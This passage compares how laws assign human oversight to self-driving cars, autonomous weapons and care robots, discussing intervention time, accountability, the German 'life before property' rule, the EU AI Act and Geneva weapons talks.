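Part of the difference comes from how much time people have to intervene. A nurse usually has time to respond when a patient refuses a tablet, but no supervisor could step in before an unavoidable crash, so the German parliament set the priorities beforehand. The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. Chen and colleagues describe it as subjecting self-driving cars to strict assessment and human supervision, but the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for cars to separate vehicle law.

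Governments insist on human judgment in the use of weapons because killing is often a weapon's purpose. Regulators can treat a death caused by a car as a failure and demand fewer of them, but a weapon that kills may have worked perfectly, so a safety standard cannot show whether the killing was justified. Time pressure does not explain the different rules, since an incoming missile leaves no more time to react than a child in the road. Requiring human judgment also means that a court has somebody to question afterwards. Armies have reason to accept the requirement too, because commanders don't want weapons to start attacks they never intended.

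The rules also depend on the rule-makers' own interests. A transport ministry regulates companies that need its permission to use the roads, while the governments negotiating in Geneva are writing rules for their own armies, and any one of them can block the result. This is probably why the agreed wording leaves each army so much room to decide what counts as control.

In care, the rules are strict about hazards that engineers know how to measure but vague about respecting the patient. Germany was able to write "life before property" into law because almost everyone agrees with it. A patient's health and her right to refuse can't be ranked as simply, and legislators have not tried. If a patient refuses, and the care home has not agreed with her how long the robot should wait before asking again, the robot will follow the manufacturer's default.
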